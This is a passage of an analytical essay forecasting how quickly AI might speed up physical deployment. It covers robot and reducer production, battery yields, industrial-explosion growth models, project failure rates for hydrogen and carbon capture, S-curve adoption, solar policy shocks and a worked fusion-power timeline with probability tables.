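The war cases could also make the estimates too high, because governments could order car makers to build tanks and nobody is likely to do the same for robots, or too low, because the profits from replacing manual labour could attract far more money than any of these shocks did. The sample also includes only industries that did expand. Adding shocks that manufacturers failed to meet would probably lower the range, just as adding failed technologies to a reference class lowers its success rate.

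### Counting factories and parts

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in 6 to 9 months with unlimited money, though 10 to 12 is usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months, which helps Western companies more than Chinese ones. So even without AI, a factory's location can change construction time by a factor of two or three.

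One estimate of how many factories the world would need starts from RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory run by the American company Agility. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. The estimate assumes RoboFab will reach 60 percent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operators. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, far below the assumed 6,000, so the similarity to car factories is better support for the estimate.

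For components, the calculation is:

most robots per year = (world output of the part × share available to robot makers) / parts per robot

The forecaster does this for every part and takes the lowest answer. Cameras, bearings and batteries are far from limiting production. The scarce parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid in the study needs 6, which allows 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers, at 2 million a year and 4 per robot, give the same limit. This limit is about 30 times the 2025 output, but it assumes that robot makers get every reducer. If other industries kept half, the limit would be 250,000.

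The number of reducers a robot needs also depends on its design. Denain and Rivière assume fairly simple hands. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 motorised joints per hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But better software sometimes makes up for simple hardware, and a warehouse robot may not need fingers.

Reducer makers can expand because their parts need tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow fourfold by 2030 on current plans. They think it could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

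Growth of 10 to 30 times in three years means multiplying output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year. AI chips are a recent comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor output, so packaging and memory held back production. Packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, multiplying by about 2.2 each year. That supports the low end of the reducer estimate, but the high end would need suppliers to expand faster than chip packaging did during an enormous investment boom.

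### Why the two totals differ

The parts count gives lower totals than the war cases for robots that need dedicated factories.

| Annual output at the end of 2030 | From past shocks | Clearly achievable, from factories and parts | Plausible, from factories and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |

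Much of the gap comes from the time needed to open the first new factories. If the shock arrives at the end of 2027, companies spend much of 2028 building them, which leaves about two years of fast production instead of three. If humanoid output keeps its old pace through 2028 and grows at the post-shock rate only in 2029 and 2030, the estimate falls from 10–30 million to about 6–15 million, close to the count from parts.

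Drones are a check on this explanation because they need neither special factories nor precision reducers. The methods roughly agree for drones. Extrapolating from past shocks gives 150 to 600 million, while 100 to 200 million looks achievable and 300 to 500 million looks ambitious.

But subtracting a year from every historical growth rate could count part of the delay twice, because wartime manufacturers also had to build and convert plants. The parts count can underestimate growth, because it lists the obstacles visible now and makes little allowance for substitutes that engineers would find under pressure. Where the two methods disagree, the lower total seems the better central estimate for the first two or three years, since an unfinished factory can't produce anything, however high demand is. After that, the growth rates from past shocks deserve more weight.

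### Battery factories after they open

A finished factory still has to raise its yield, the share of output that is fit to sell rather than scrapped. In battery cell production, scrap rates of 15 to 30 percent are common in the first few years, and rates are still around 10 percent after five years, according to Fraunhofer FFB's *New white paper published*. Each percentage point of scrap costs about €30,000 a day, so a plant running at full capacity with 30 percent scrap loses about €900,000 a day.

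This makes announced capacity a poor forecast of output. Fraunhofer's *Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production* calculates that the plants companies had built or announced in Europe by May 2024 would have a total capacity of 1,837 gigawatt-hours a year if every one reached its largest planned size. McKinsey's *Gigafactory delivery on time* puts global demand for high-performance batteries at only about 1,600. The same article discusses plants that start production late, which is expensive when a single plant can cost $1 billion to $7 billion.

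Software that analyses production data might help battery factories raise yield sooner. A large factory can generate up to 10 billion data points a day, and the IEA thinks AI can use them to detect faults, predict performance and introduce new chemistries faster. But it gives no measured improvement in yield or in the time factories take to raise it. The closest figure in its analysis is for energy use, which it projects existing AI applications could cut by 8 percent in light industry by 2035 if widely adopted.

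The gain from better yield is also limited. If AI cut scrap from 30 percent to 10 on the day a plant opened, the plant would sell 90 of every 100 cells instead of 70, or 29 percent more. In an industry that doubles its output every year, that equals a little over four months of growth. The savings could matter more than the extra cells, because a plant that loses less money in its first years is easier to finance and more likely to survive. But until someone compares scrap rates at the same age in similar plants with and without the software, the low end of the speed-up for this step should stay at 1.

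### Robots that build robots and factories

All of this assumes that people build the factories. If robots could build them, each generation of robots could help make a larger one. Denain and Rivière leave this out because it would matter only after companies had deployed many capable robots.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the change to come in stages. At first AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Roughly twofold would come from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from people moving out of desk jobs. Later, robots would replace the workers and build more robots and factories. In the end, very small machines might copy themselves much faster than large ones.

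The twofold gain per worker is plausible. Based on the interviews at American reactor sites, eliminating all waiting for tools and materials would have raised productive time by a factor of 1.8. The threefold gain from better management is harder to defend. It is based on differences in productivity between firms, and some of those differences surely reflect better machines or locations, which AI could not provide to every firm at once.

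For the robot stage, they estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. American manufacturers' physical capital is worth about twice the value they add in a year, so factories that made only more factories could copy themselves in roughly two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one year or less. A second method, which they give less weight, estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. They get about five months, then lengthen it for practical delays and shorten it for cheaper design work, again arriving at about a year.

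Growth would then accelerate as robots got cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Starting from a one-year doubling time, a thousandfold increase would take about 7.5 years if this took five doublings and about 2 years if it took one. The fast case matches an estimate for robots by the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. The record of energy technologies is a reason for more caution, since even solar modules need almost three doublings to halve in cost. A robot economy would also need power stations and buildings, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that whichever part grew slowest could hold back the rest.

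*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar starting figure from better data. US statisticians publish input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used the 2017 tables to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it put its output back into more machines, factories and robots. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of its output and because extra factories would have no workers.

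A simple model shows how much construction time matters. Treat the whole economy as one kind of factory:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here *g* is the growth rate, *L* is the construction time in years, and *a* is the rate at which existing factories produce new ones. The exponential appears because factories opening today were started *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller. If *a* is 0.69 and construction is instant, output doubles every year.

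| Construction time | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| 9 months (a fast project in China) | 1.4 years |
| 2 years (a typical Western plant) | 2.0 years |
| 5 years (a project delayed by permits or a grid connection) | 3.1 years |

In an interview with the research group Forethought, Binder argued that doubling roughly every year would still be possible under heavy regulation. In this model, that is true only if construction times stay short despite the regulation, although even doubling every three years would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

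Binder estimates that if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, total output would take several years to double, because the economy has few robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. During this transition, electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. These figures are more relevant to energy forecasts than the headline annual doubling.

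The wartime record partly supports both sides. Fighter plane output nearly tripled each year, so heavy industry can grow at the speed Binder describes. But planes and tanks were single products, and governments took factories and workers from other industries to make them. In an industrial explosion, nearly every industry that supplies the machines would have to grow at the same time, which no economy has done at anything like this pace. Binder would answer that past economies could not manufacture workers.

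The remaining assumption is that robots can do all the physical work. Binder thinks having people still do a few tasks would delay growth only modestly, because if they had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could support a twentyfold expansion. This requires workers who can learn the remaining task and live near the site, and robots that can do the other 19. Denain and Rivière note that most of today's humanoids do little useful work. A forecaster can treat the industrial explosion as a separate scenario with its own probability, instead of raising every growth rate slightly to account for it.

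### Checking a forecast against chip output

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions, whether AI progress would speed up threefold. This meant that effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

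The specialists gave this a median chance of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing was unlikely and expected any speed-up to come mainly from improving models after their main training run. They disagreed much more about the effects on the physical world. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year, the specialists' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Even in Binder's scenario, electricity takes about four years to double the first time, so a one-year doubling would have to come well into the boom. These numbers are only suggestive, because the survey had 18 participants and none were chosen for their knowledge of factories.

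So far, the 2026 data on chips fit the forecast about physical computing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year isn't directly comparable because it measures growth in the total stock of chips since 2022, which includes the 2023 surge.

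Tripling the pace of 2.5-fold a year would mean almost 16-fold growth a year, or output doubling every quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful design. Sustaining that pace across the industry would be harder, since AI companies' capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

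Chip output is an imperfect check on the pilot, which asked about the computing behind AI models. The leading developers probably use less than half of AI computing, so they could expand their computing faster for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, even if chip output grew no faster.

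## Estimating how fast projects get approved, connected and built

A factory that can make thousands of electrolysers a year adds nothing to the energy supply until customers order them and someone approves, finances and builds the sites where they will run. A forecast of deployment could start from the lists that developers publish of projects they intend to build. Researchers have compared such lists with the projects that opened for green hydrogen and carbon capture.

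### What became of announced projects

Green hydrogen is hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity. Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, tracked 190 projects due to open in 2023. By 2021, developers had announced 4.3 gigawatts of capacity for 2023. This fell to 2.6 gigawatts in the 2022 list of projects and 1.0 in the 2023 list. Projects totaling 0.3 gigawatts, or 7 percent of the original total, opened on schedule.

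Even 7 percent overstates how well the original list did. Almost none of the capacity on the 2021 list opened on time, as 86 percent ran late and 14 percent disappeared from the database. Three percent of the capacity on the 2022 list opened on time. Most of the 0.3 gigawatts must therefore have come from projects that developers announced later or had postponed from an earlier year.

A project's status helped somewhat in predicting whether it would open on time. No project without a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money, opened on time. Among those that had reached that point or begun construction by 2022, only 8 percent met the 2023 date.

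The pandemic, Europe's energy crisis and rising interest rates all hit these projects, and Odenweller and Ueckerdt say it will take some years to tell whether the failures were exceptional. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, an update from Ueckerdt's research group, gives the first newer figure, which is no better. Only 0.5 gigawatts opened out of 12.5 announced a year earlier, or 4 percent. Yet installed capacity has grown by more than 50 percent a year over the past five years. An industry can miss nearly all of its announced dates and still grow very fast, so a completion rate can correct a list of announced projects but is a poor guide to growth by itself.

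Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, found that developers did not build 88 percent of the carbon capture capacity planned for projects between 1972 and 2018. This figure isn't directly comparable with the hydrogen figures, which count a plant that opens two years late as a miss. The failure rate for power station projects was over 90 percent. Today's plans are more varied, and if each type of project fails as often as it did in the past, the overall rate would be 76 percent. Their optimistic case is based on early American nuclear power, another large, complex and policy-driven technology, where 45 percent of planned capacity failed.

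These failure rates would be far too high for solar or wind farms. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that complex, customised technologies fail at rates like these and that highly modular ones do not. Complexity and customisation, which predict a slow fall in cost, therefore also help a forecaster decide how much to discount for failure.

### Discounting a list of plans

The calculation that Kazlou and colleagues make for carbon capture is simple:

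future capacity = capacity operating now + planned additions × (1 − failure rate)

When the study began its projection, plants could capture about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and developers planned to add about 300 million by 2030. Projects take five years on average from announcement to completion, so those announced as late as 2025 could still be finished by 2030. The second column of results assumes that the planned additions double by 2025.

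| Failure rate | Capacity in 2030, plans as of 2022 (million tonnes a year) | Capacity in 2030 if plans double |
|---|---|---|
| 88% (past carbon capture projects) | 70 | 110 |
| 76% (adjusted for type of project) | 110 | 180 |
| 45% (early American nuclear power) | 200 | 370 |

Kazlou and colleagues put the feasible upper limit at 370 million tonnes, while the IEA's 2023 net-zero emissions scenario needs about 1,000 million. They had a precedent for discounting developers' plans. If developers had built everything in an earlier wave of plans, capacity today would be about 270 million tonnes instead of 40 million.

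The same approach gives a rough forecast for hydrogen. By 2023 developers had announced 422 gigawatts for 2030, with 97 percent of that capacity still at the concept or feasibility-study stage. If 4 to 7 percent is built on time, 17 to 30 gigawatts would be operating by then. A forecast can also start from the roughly 0.9 gigawatts operating in 2023 instead of the announcements. Growth of 50 percent a year for seven years would bring that to about 16 gigawatts.

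Odenweller and Ueckerdt instead start from the subsidies governments had announced. They estimate that this money could support 61 gigawatts by 2030 without a carbon price, with a range of 32 to 106. The top of that range is only a quarter of the capacity on the list.

The close match between 16 and 17 is partly luck. The on-time rates come from lists drawn up a year or two before the deadline, whereas the 2030 list was drawn up seven years ahead. The longer period gives late projects more time to finish, but a list that looks so far ahead also contains more ideas that will never get funding. Developers may announce projects partly to attract attention or subsidies, according to Odenweller and Ueckerdt, and they risk little by doing so when the date is distant.

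### Why early growth says little about the final level

Lists of projects cover only the next five years or so. For longer forecasts, researchers fit an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, describes the growth rate at each point with this formula:

growth rate = k × (1 − (Y / L)^β)

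Here *Y* is the amount in use, *L* is the final level, *k* is the initial growth rate, and *β* sets the shape. The common logistic curve is symmetric and has *β* = 1. Wagenvoort gathered 1,362 records of adoption and kept 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had come close to their final level. A *β* of about 2/3 fitted them best. On that curve, annual additions peak when use reaches about 46 percent of the final level, compared with 50 percent on the logistic curve, and the approach to the final level is slower than the initial rise.

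The table shows the growth rate of a technology that starts at 30 percent a year.

| Share of final level reached | Growth with β = 2/3 | Growth with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.9% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| 25% | 18.1% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 15.0% |

Until a technology reaches a few percent of its final level, the slowdown in its growth is smaller than ordinary year-to-year variation, so forecasters cannot tell from the data whether it will grow 20-fold or 1,000-fold. Extending the exponential trend will eventually give a forecast that is far too high. Fitting an S-curve too early usually gives one that is too low, because standard methods treat random dips as the start of levelling off. Wagenvoort found that these methods tend to set the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30 percent of the curve is visible.

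Wagenvoort's own method starts from the range of growth rates in the 120 histories and updates it with data on the technology in question. In hindcasts starting from the point when a technology had reached 5 percent of its final level, the typical error was less than a factor of two, even decades ahead. The forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow at the upper end, so Wagenvoort widened them before forecasting solar and wind. The figures are in petawatt-hours (PWh) a year. The world generated 31 PWh of electricity in 2024.

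| | Output in 2024 | Median forecast for 2050 | 90 percent range | Share of final level reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.9 | 80 | 13 to 470 | 0.3% to 14% |
| Wind | just over 2 | 5 | 4 to 17 | 12% to 63% |

Wind's growth has begun to slow, so the data give some idea of its ceiling. Solar was still growing almost exponentially, and its range spans a factor of 36. Expressed as average growth, the range is narrower, from about 8 to 24 percent a year.

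The upper end of the solar forecast, 470 PWh, is hard to believe because it is 15 times today's electricity supply. Even the median equals all the useful energy the world consumes today. The curve doesn't account for cost, competition or demand, so a forecaster has good reason to cut the upper tail. The sample also includes only technologies that succeeded, as do the cases of Gross and colleagues.

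National records give a tighter limit. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) looked for countries where growth had stopped accelerating. In those countries, onshore wind at its fastest typically added 0.8 percent of total electricity supply each year, and the middle half of countries fell between 0.6 and 1.1 percent. At 0.8 percent a year, wind takes 25 years to add 20 percent of supply.

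Countries that started later generally moved through the early phases faster, but Cherp and colleagues found that they did not reach higher peak rates. If AI has a similar effect, a technology could take off years earlier without countries later installing it any faster. The study predates the solar boom of the past few years, so its peaks may be too low for solar.

### Desk work and waiting

Projects stall over permits, grid connections, finance, skilled labour and demand. Published completion rates don't separate developers who used AI from those who didn't, so they give no measured speed-up for any of these delays, and the low end of each range stays at 1 (no speed-up). A forecaster can still set the high end by splitting each delay into desk work, which software might do, and waiting or physical work, which it can't.

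Faster desk work would probably help most with grid connection. Before a power plant connects, engineers simulate its effect on the network, and a backlog of requests forms when they can't keep up. If 600 projects are waiting and the grid operator completes 150 studies a year, a new applicant waits four years, mostly for other projects' studies. Software that let the same staff complete 450 a year would cut the wait to 16 months. But if quicker answers led developers to file enough speculative requests to triple the queue, the wait would return to four years.

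After the study, crews may still have to build lines and substations, and the grid has to be able to use the power. In the first half of 2026, the clean electricity that China's grid could not absorb equaled Mexico's annual consumption, according to Radio Farda's *افزایش ظرفیت توسعه انرژی‌های پاک در جهان*.

Permits involve a lot of writing and checking, which AI can plausibly speed up. It cannot shorten a legal consultation period or a wildlife survey that has to cover a full breeding season, and a well-written application doesn't help when a government has decided to stop issuing permits. Software can prepare documents for lenders in days, but lenders may still want to see a first plant run for a year. Better scheduling could reduce the time crews spend waiting for tools, as the interviews at American reactor sites suggest, but it does not increase the number of trained electricians.

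Faster paperwork does the least to shorten delays caused by weak demand. In 2024 green hydrogen cost over seven times as much as natural gas, a difference of about $150 per megawatt-hour, and $121 per megawatt-hour more than hydrogen made from fossil fuels. Odenweller and Ueckerdt list a lack of purchase agreements among the main reasons projects fail. In their central estimate, green hydrogen does not become competitive by 2050 without a carbon price. With a carbon price that rises in line with EU climate targets, it matches the cost of fossil-based hydrogen in 2034 and natural gas in 2044. AI would have to cut the cost of green hydrogen by more than 85 percent to match natural gas today.

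The next table breaks down a hypothetical project lasting five years, the average for carbon capture projects. The split between desk work and everything else is illustrative.

| Step | Years now | Of which desk work | Years if desk work is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Grid connection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Finance and sales contracts | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Construction | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.82 |
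| Total | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.83 |

The overall speed-up is 1.3, and instant desk work would raise it only to 1.35.

A shorter project might also be more likely to finish, since there is less time for interest rates to rise or a subsidy to end. If 88 percent of projects fail over five years and the risk is the same each year, about 35 percent of the remaining projects fail annually. Shortening the schedule to 3.83 years would then raise the share that survive from 12 to 20 percent, so about two thirds more plants would be built. The gain would be much smaller if most projects fail because their product is too expensive, as the hydrogen record suggests, since those projects would fail on a shorter schedule too.

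### Solar after two governments changed the rules

In October 2025 the IEA lowered its forecast for renewable capacity added between 2025 and 2030 by 5 percent, or 248 gigawatts. Solar made up more than 70 percent of the reduction, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*. The agency cut its solar forecast by 140 gigawatts for the United States and 129 gigawatts for China, and raised its forecasts for India, the Middle East and North Africa.

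The reasons were mostly changes in policy. The IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* cites the early end of American tax credits, new import restrictions and limits on permits for wind and solar projects on federal land. China had also moved from fixed prices for renewable electricity towards market prices. The IEA still expected low costs to keep solar growing.

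A forecaster who dismissed the cut because the IEA has long underestimated solar would have looked right for 2025 but wrong for 2026. The agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts of new solar in 2025, and the world installed 634. For 2026, its 2025 edition expected only a slight slowdown. Its 2026 edition, published in November, puts the total at 547 gigawatts, a fall of 14 percent and the first in over a decade (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*).

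Most of the fall came from China, which installed over 60 percent of the world's new solar in 2025. Its additions dropped by almost 55 percent in the first nine months of 2026, after auctions replaced fixed prices (Kizhakedath 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*). The IEA now expects 632 gigawatts in 2030, down from close to 700 in its forecast a year earlier. Its six-year total is still 3.6 terawatts, but it now covers 2026–2031 instead of 2025–2030 (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*).

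The fall should make panels only about 1 percent more expensive than if installations had stayed level. The world had about 2.2 terawatts of solar at the end of 2024, so the 87 gigawatts missing from 2026 lower cumulative production by about 2.5 percent, and the 1 percent follows from an experience rate of 23 percent. A forecaster could have predicted cost correctly and still been badly wrong about installations, so a forecast of installations needs an explicit probability that a large market changes its rules.

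Some specialists could not forecast accurately even a few months ahead. Øvrebø reports that in August the research company BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 gigawatts for 2026, and that by the end of November it had cut the figure to 556.

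## Two worked forecasts: fusion power and solid-state batteries

Developers of fusion power and solid-state batteries have missed their target dates for years, and companies in both fields now promise products soon. Both forecasts below follow the same procedure: defining an event, estimating how long the remaining steps would take without AI, applying a speed-up to each step, and counting the doublings of production needed to reach a stated cost. Most inputs are judgements, marked J in the tables. All dates count from early December 2026.

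### Seventy years of fusion dates

Fusion joins light atoms into heavier ones and releases energy. The fuel has to be a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their nuclei, and most developers hold it in place with magnets. The most common magnetic machine is the doughnut-shaped tokamak.

| Date set in | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, chairing a UN conference on atomic energy: controlled fusion energy within two decades | Not achieved by 1975 |
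| 1980 | US Congress, in a fusion law: a demonstration plant by about 2000 | Nobody built one |
| 2006 | ITER, the international tokamak in France: first plasma in 2016 | The 2024 schedule starts research in 2034 |
| 2021 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems: net energy from SPARC by 2025 | Still under construction in August 2026 |
| 2021 | Helion: net electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024 | Polaris started running only at the end of 2024 |

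Delays at the two most recent construction projects give a rough correction to current forecasts. ITER was expected to take 10 years and is now expected to take 28, or 2.8 times as long, although the machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete than the one planned for 2016. If SPARC reaches net energy in 2027, it will have taken six years instead of four, or 1.5 times as long. Commonwealth expects its first power plant, ARC in Virginia, to supply the grid in the early 2030s. If that means 2032, SPARC's ratio moves the date to about 2034 and ITER's moves it to about 2041.

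### The leading projects in late 2026

SPARC is a tokamak that Commonwealth is building in Massachusetts to demonstrate net fusion energy, meaning that the plasma releases more energy than the heating systems put into it. Shankland (2026), who works for the company, notes in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has done this so far. Net fusion energy is much easier to achieve than net electricity, because a power plant must also run its magnets, pumps and heaters and loses energy when it turns heat into electricity.

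Commonwealth's chief executive said in August that SPARC was "about 80% complete", and experts disagreed about when fusion could become commercial (Trabish, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). That month the company raised $1 billion, the industry's largest funding round since Commonwealth's own in 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). In June it had announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026), which can't include results from SPARC because SPARC had not yet run.

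Helion has the earliest target date, with plans to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028 (Tech Times, 2026, *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion*). Its plant, Orion, is under construction in Malaga, Washington, and in June the state granted it two licences, for radioactive materials and air emissions (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*). By September the company was hedging on when it would sell electricity (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). A week later it added $35 million to its funding round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

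ITER will not generate electricity. Its 2024 schedule puts the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel most planned fusion plants would burn, in 2039, so private companies expect to overtake it.

In the 2023 annual survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, most member companies expected the first fusion plant to supply a grid by 2035. These companies need investors, which gives them a reason to name early dates. AIP, a physics publisher, reports optimism about pilot plants within a decade but doesn't expect fusion on the grid until the mid-2040s.

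### What AI has done for fusion

The most direct evidence comes from PACMAN, control software that Princeton researchers tested in five experiments on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes how the software collects the machine's measurements, uses several AI models to predict what the plasma will do, turns the predictions into commands, and checks those commands against hardware limits. This loop takes about 20 milliseconds. In one experiment, a model predicted a tearing mode, an instability that degrades the plasma, about 200 milliseconds ahead, and the controller prevented it. Conventional controllers can react only after a tearing mode has begun.

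The time the team needed to install each model matters more for a forecast. Building PACMAN and adding the first model took months, while adding the second took a couple of days. Some of that gain comes from reusing the framework, as it would with any good software. These results belong to the demonstration stage, since they shorten the work of learning to run a machine that already exists.

AI also speeds up simulation, which helps with design and with planning experiments. Detailed plasma simulations can take days or months, but trained models can approximate parts of them in milliseconds. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (October 2025) announced a partnership with Commonwealth to use AI to keep plasma stable within a machine's limits.

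The third result is mathematical. In a magnetic machine at rest, the magnetic force has to balance the pressure of the plasma everywhere:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇p

Here **B** is the magnetic field and *p* is the pressure. For good confinement, the surfaces of equal pressure should nest inside one another like the layers of an onion bent into a ring. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that smooth solutions of this kind exist only if the shape has a symmetry, such as looking the same from every angle around the ring. This was a problem for stellarators, which confine plasma with deliberately asymmetric, twisted magnets.

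*AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 20 October that Google's Gemini 4 had helped to overturn Grad's 59-year-old conjecture in a few hours. Other researchers had already disproved it in September. For *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (2026), Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor started in July with a detailed plan for a proof. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic then filled in the technical details and wrote a version that the proof checker Lean verified. The magnetic field in their solutions vanishes along the centre line of the plasma, so the solutions are not reactor designs.

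In *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, Landreman (2026) used GPT-6 Astra Pro to find solutions simple enough to write down. One of the two families of solutions starts from a known symmetric field and stretches it by different constant factors in two horizontal directions. Stretching would normally upset the balance of forces, but here the magnetic tension grows in proportion to position, at the same rate in both directions, so the forces still balance. In October, Tracey (2026), with Landreman as a co-author, removed a further symmetry from both families in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*.

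Landreman expects the formulas to be useful for testing the codes that compute stellarator fields. That is a gain in discovery and design, but the conjecture was not what kept fusion off the grid, since engineers were already designing stellarators with those codes and SPARC is a tokamak.

The next table converts the three results into time saved, using the durations in the forecast below. It assumes that plasma control takes a quarter of the 3.5 years a developer will spend running SPARC and then the first plant, and that simulation takes six months of design (both J).

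| Result | Stage | Assumed effect | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN-type control | Demonstration | Control work 10 times faster | About 9 months |
| Faster simulation | Discovery and design | Simulation becomes instant | At most 6 months |
| Disproof of Grad's conjecture | Discovery and design | Better tests of stellarator codes | None for a tokamak |

### When a fusion plant will first sell electricity

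The event to forecast is a fusion plant producing more electricity than it uses over 30 consecutive days, with a customer paying for the surplus. The reference class of power technologies is little help, because they took 18 to 37 years to go from the laboratory to the market and fusion has already taken longer. The forecast therefore adds up the time needed for the remaining steps in the most advanced tokamak project.

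| Step | Years without AI: low, middle, high | Basis | Speed-up from AI: low, middle, high (J) | Middle, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish SPARC and reach net energy | 1.5, 2.5, 5 | J, from the 80 percent completion figure | 1, 1.2, 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Finish the plant's design, licensing and finance | 0.5, 2, 4 | J | 1, 1.5, 3 | 1.3 |
| Build the plant | 4, 8, 12 | Middle from Böhnlein and colleagues, rest J | 1, 1.15, 1.5 | 7.0 |
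| Run it until it meets the 30-day test | 0.5, 2, 5 | J | 1, 1.3, 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5, 14.5, 26 | | | 11.9 |

The building time comes from *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026), which used it for a first magnetic fusion plant after reviewing 56 earlier cost studies. The durations count only the time each step adds, so a company that prepares its site while SPARC is running will be closer to the low column. The high value for SPARC allows for the slow start of earlier tokamaks. JET in England first made plasma in 1983 and first used tritium in 1991, though its operators wanted to do years of research with ordinary fuel before using tritium.

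With every speed-up at its middle value, AI brings the date forward from 2041 to late 2038, an overall speed-up of 1.2. These middle values go beyond what researchers have measured, because they assume AI also helps with licensing documents, construction schedules and fault-finding. With every speed-up at its high value, the date is 2035.

The next table turns this into probabilities, using a typical error of a factor of 1.65 in the total time, which puts 95 percent of outcomes between about 4 and 32 years. It also uses a 70 percent chance that a tokamak ever succeeds. Helion's design is different enough to need its own estimate, so the last column includes a 5 percent chance that Helion succeeds by the end of 2030, rising to 10, 15 and 20 percent by the later dates. That column treats Helion's success and a tokamak's as independent. All of these are J.

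| By the end of | Tokamak, no AI | Tokamak, with AI | Tokamak or Helion, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Under 1% | 1% | 6% |
| 2035 | 12% | 21% | 28% |
| 2040 | 33% | 44% | 53% |
| 2050 | 59% | 64% | 72% |

AI has its largest effect in the middle of the table, where it adds about 10 points by 2040. It adds only 5 by 2050, because by then the main question is whether the machines work at all.

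### When fusion could cost $6,000 per kilowatt

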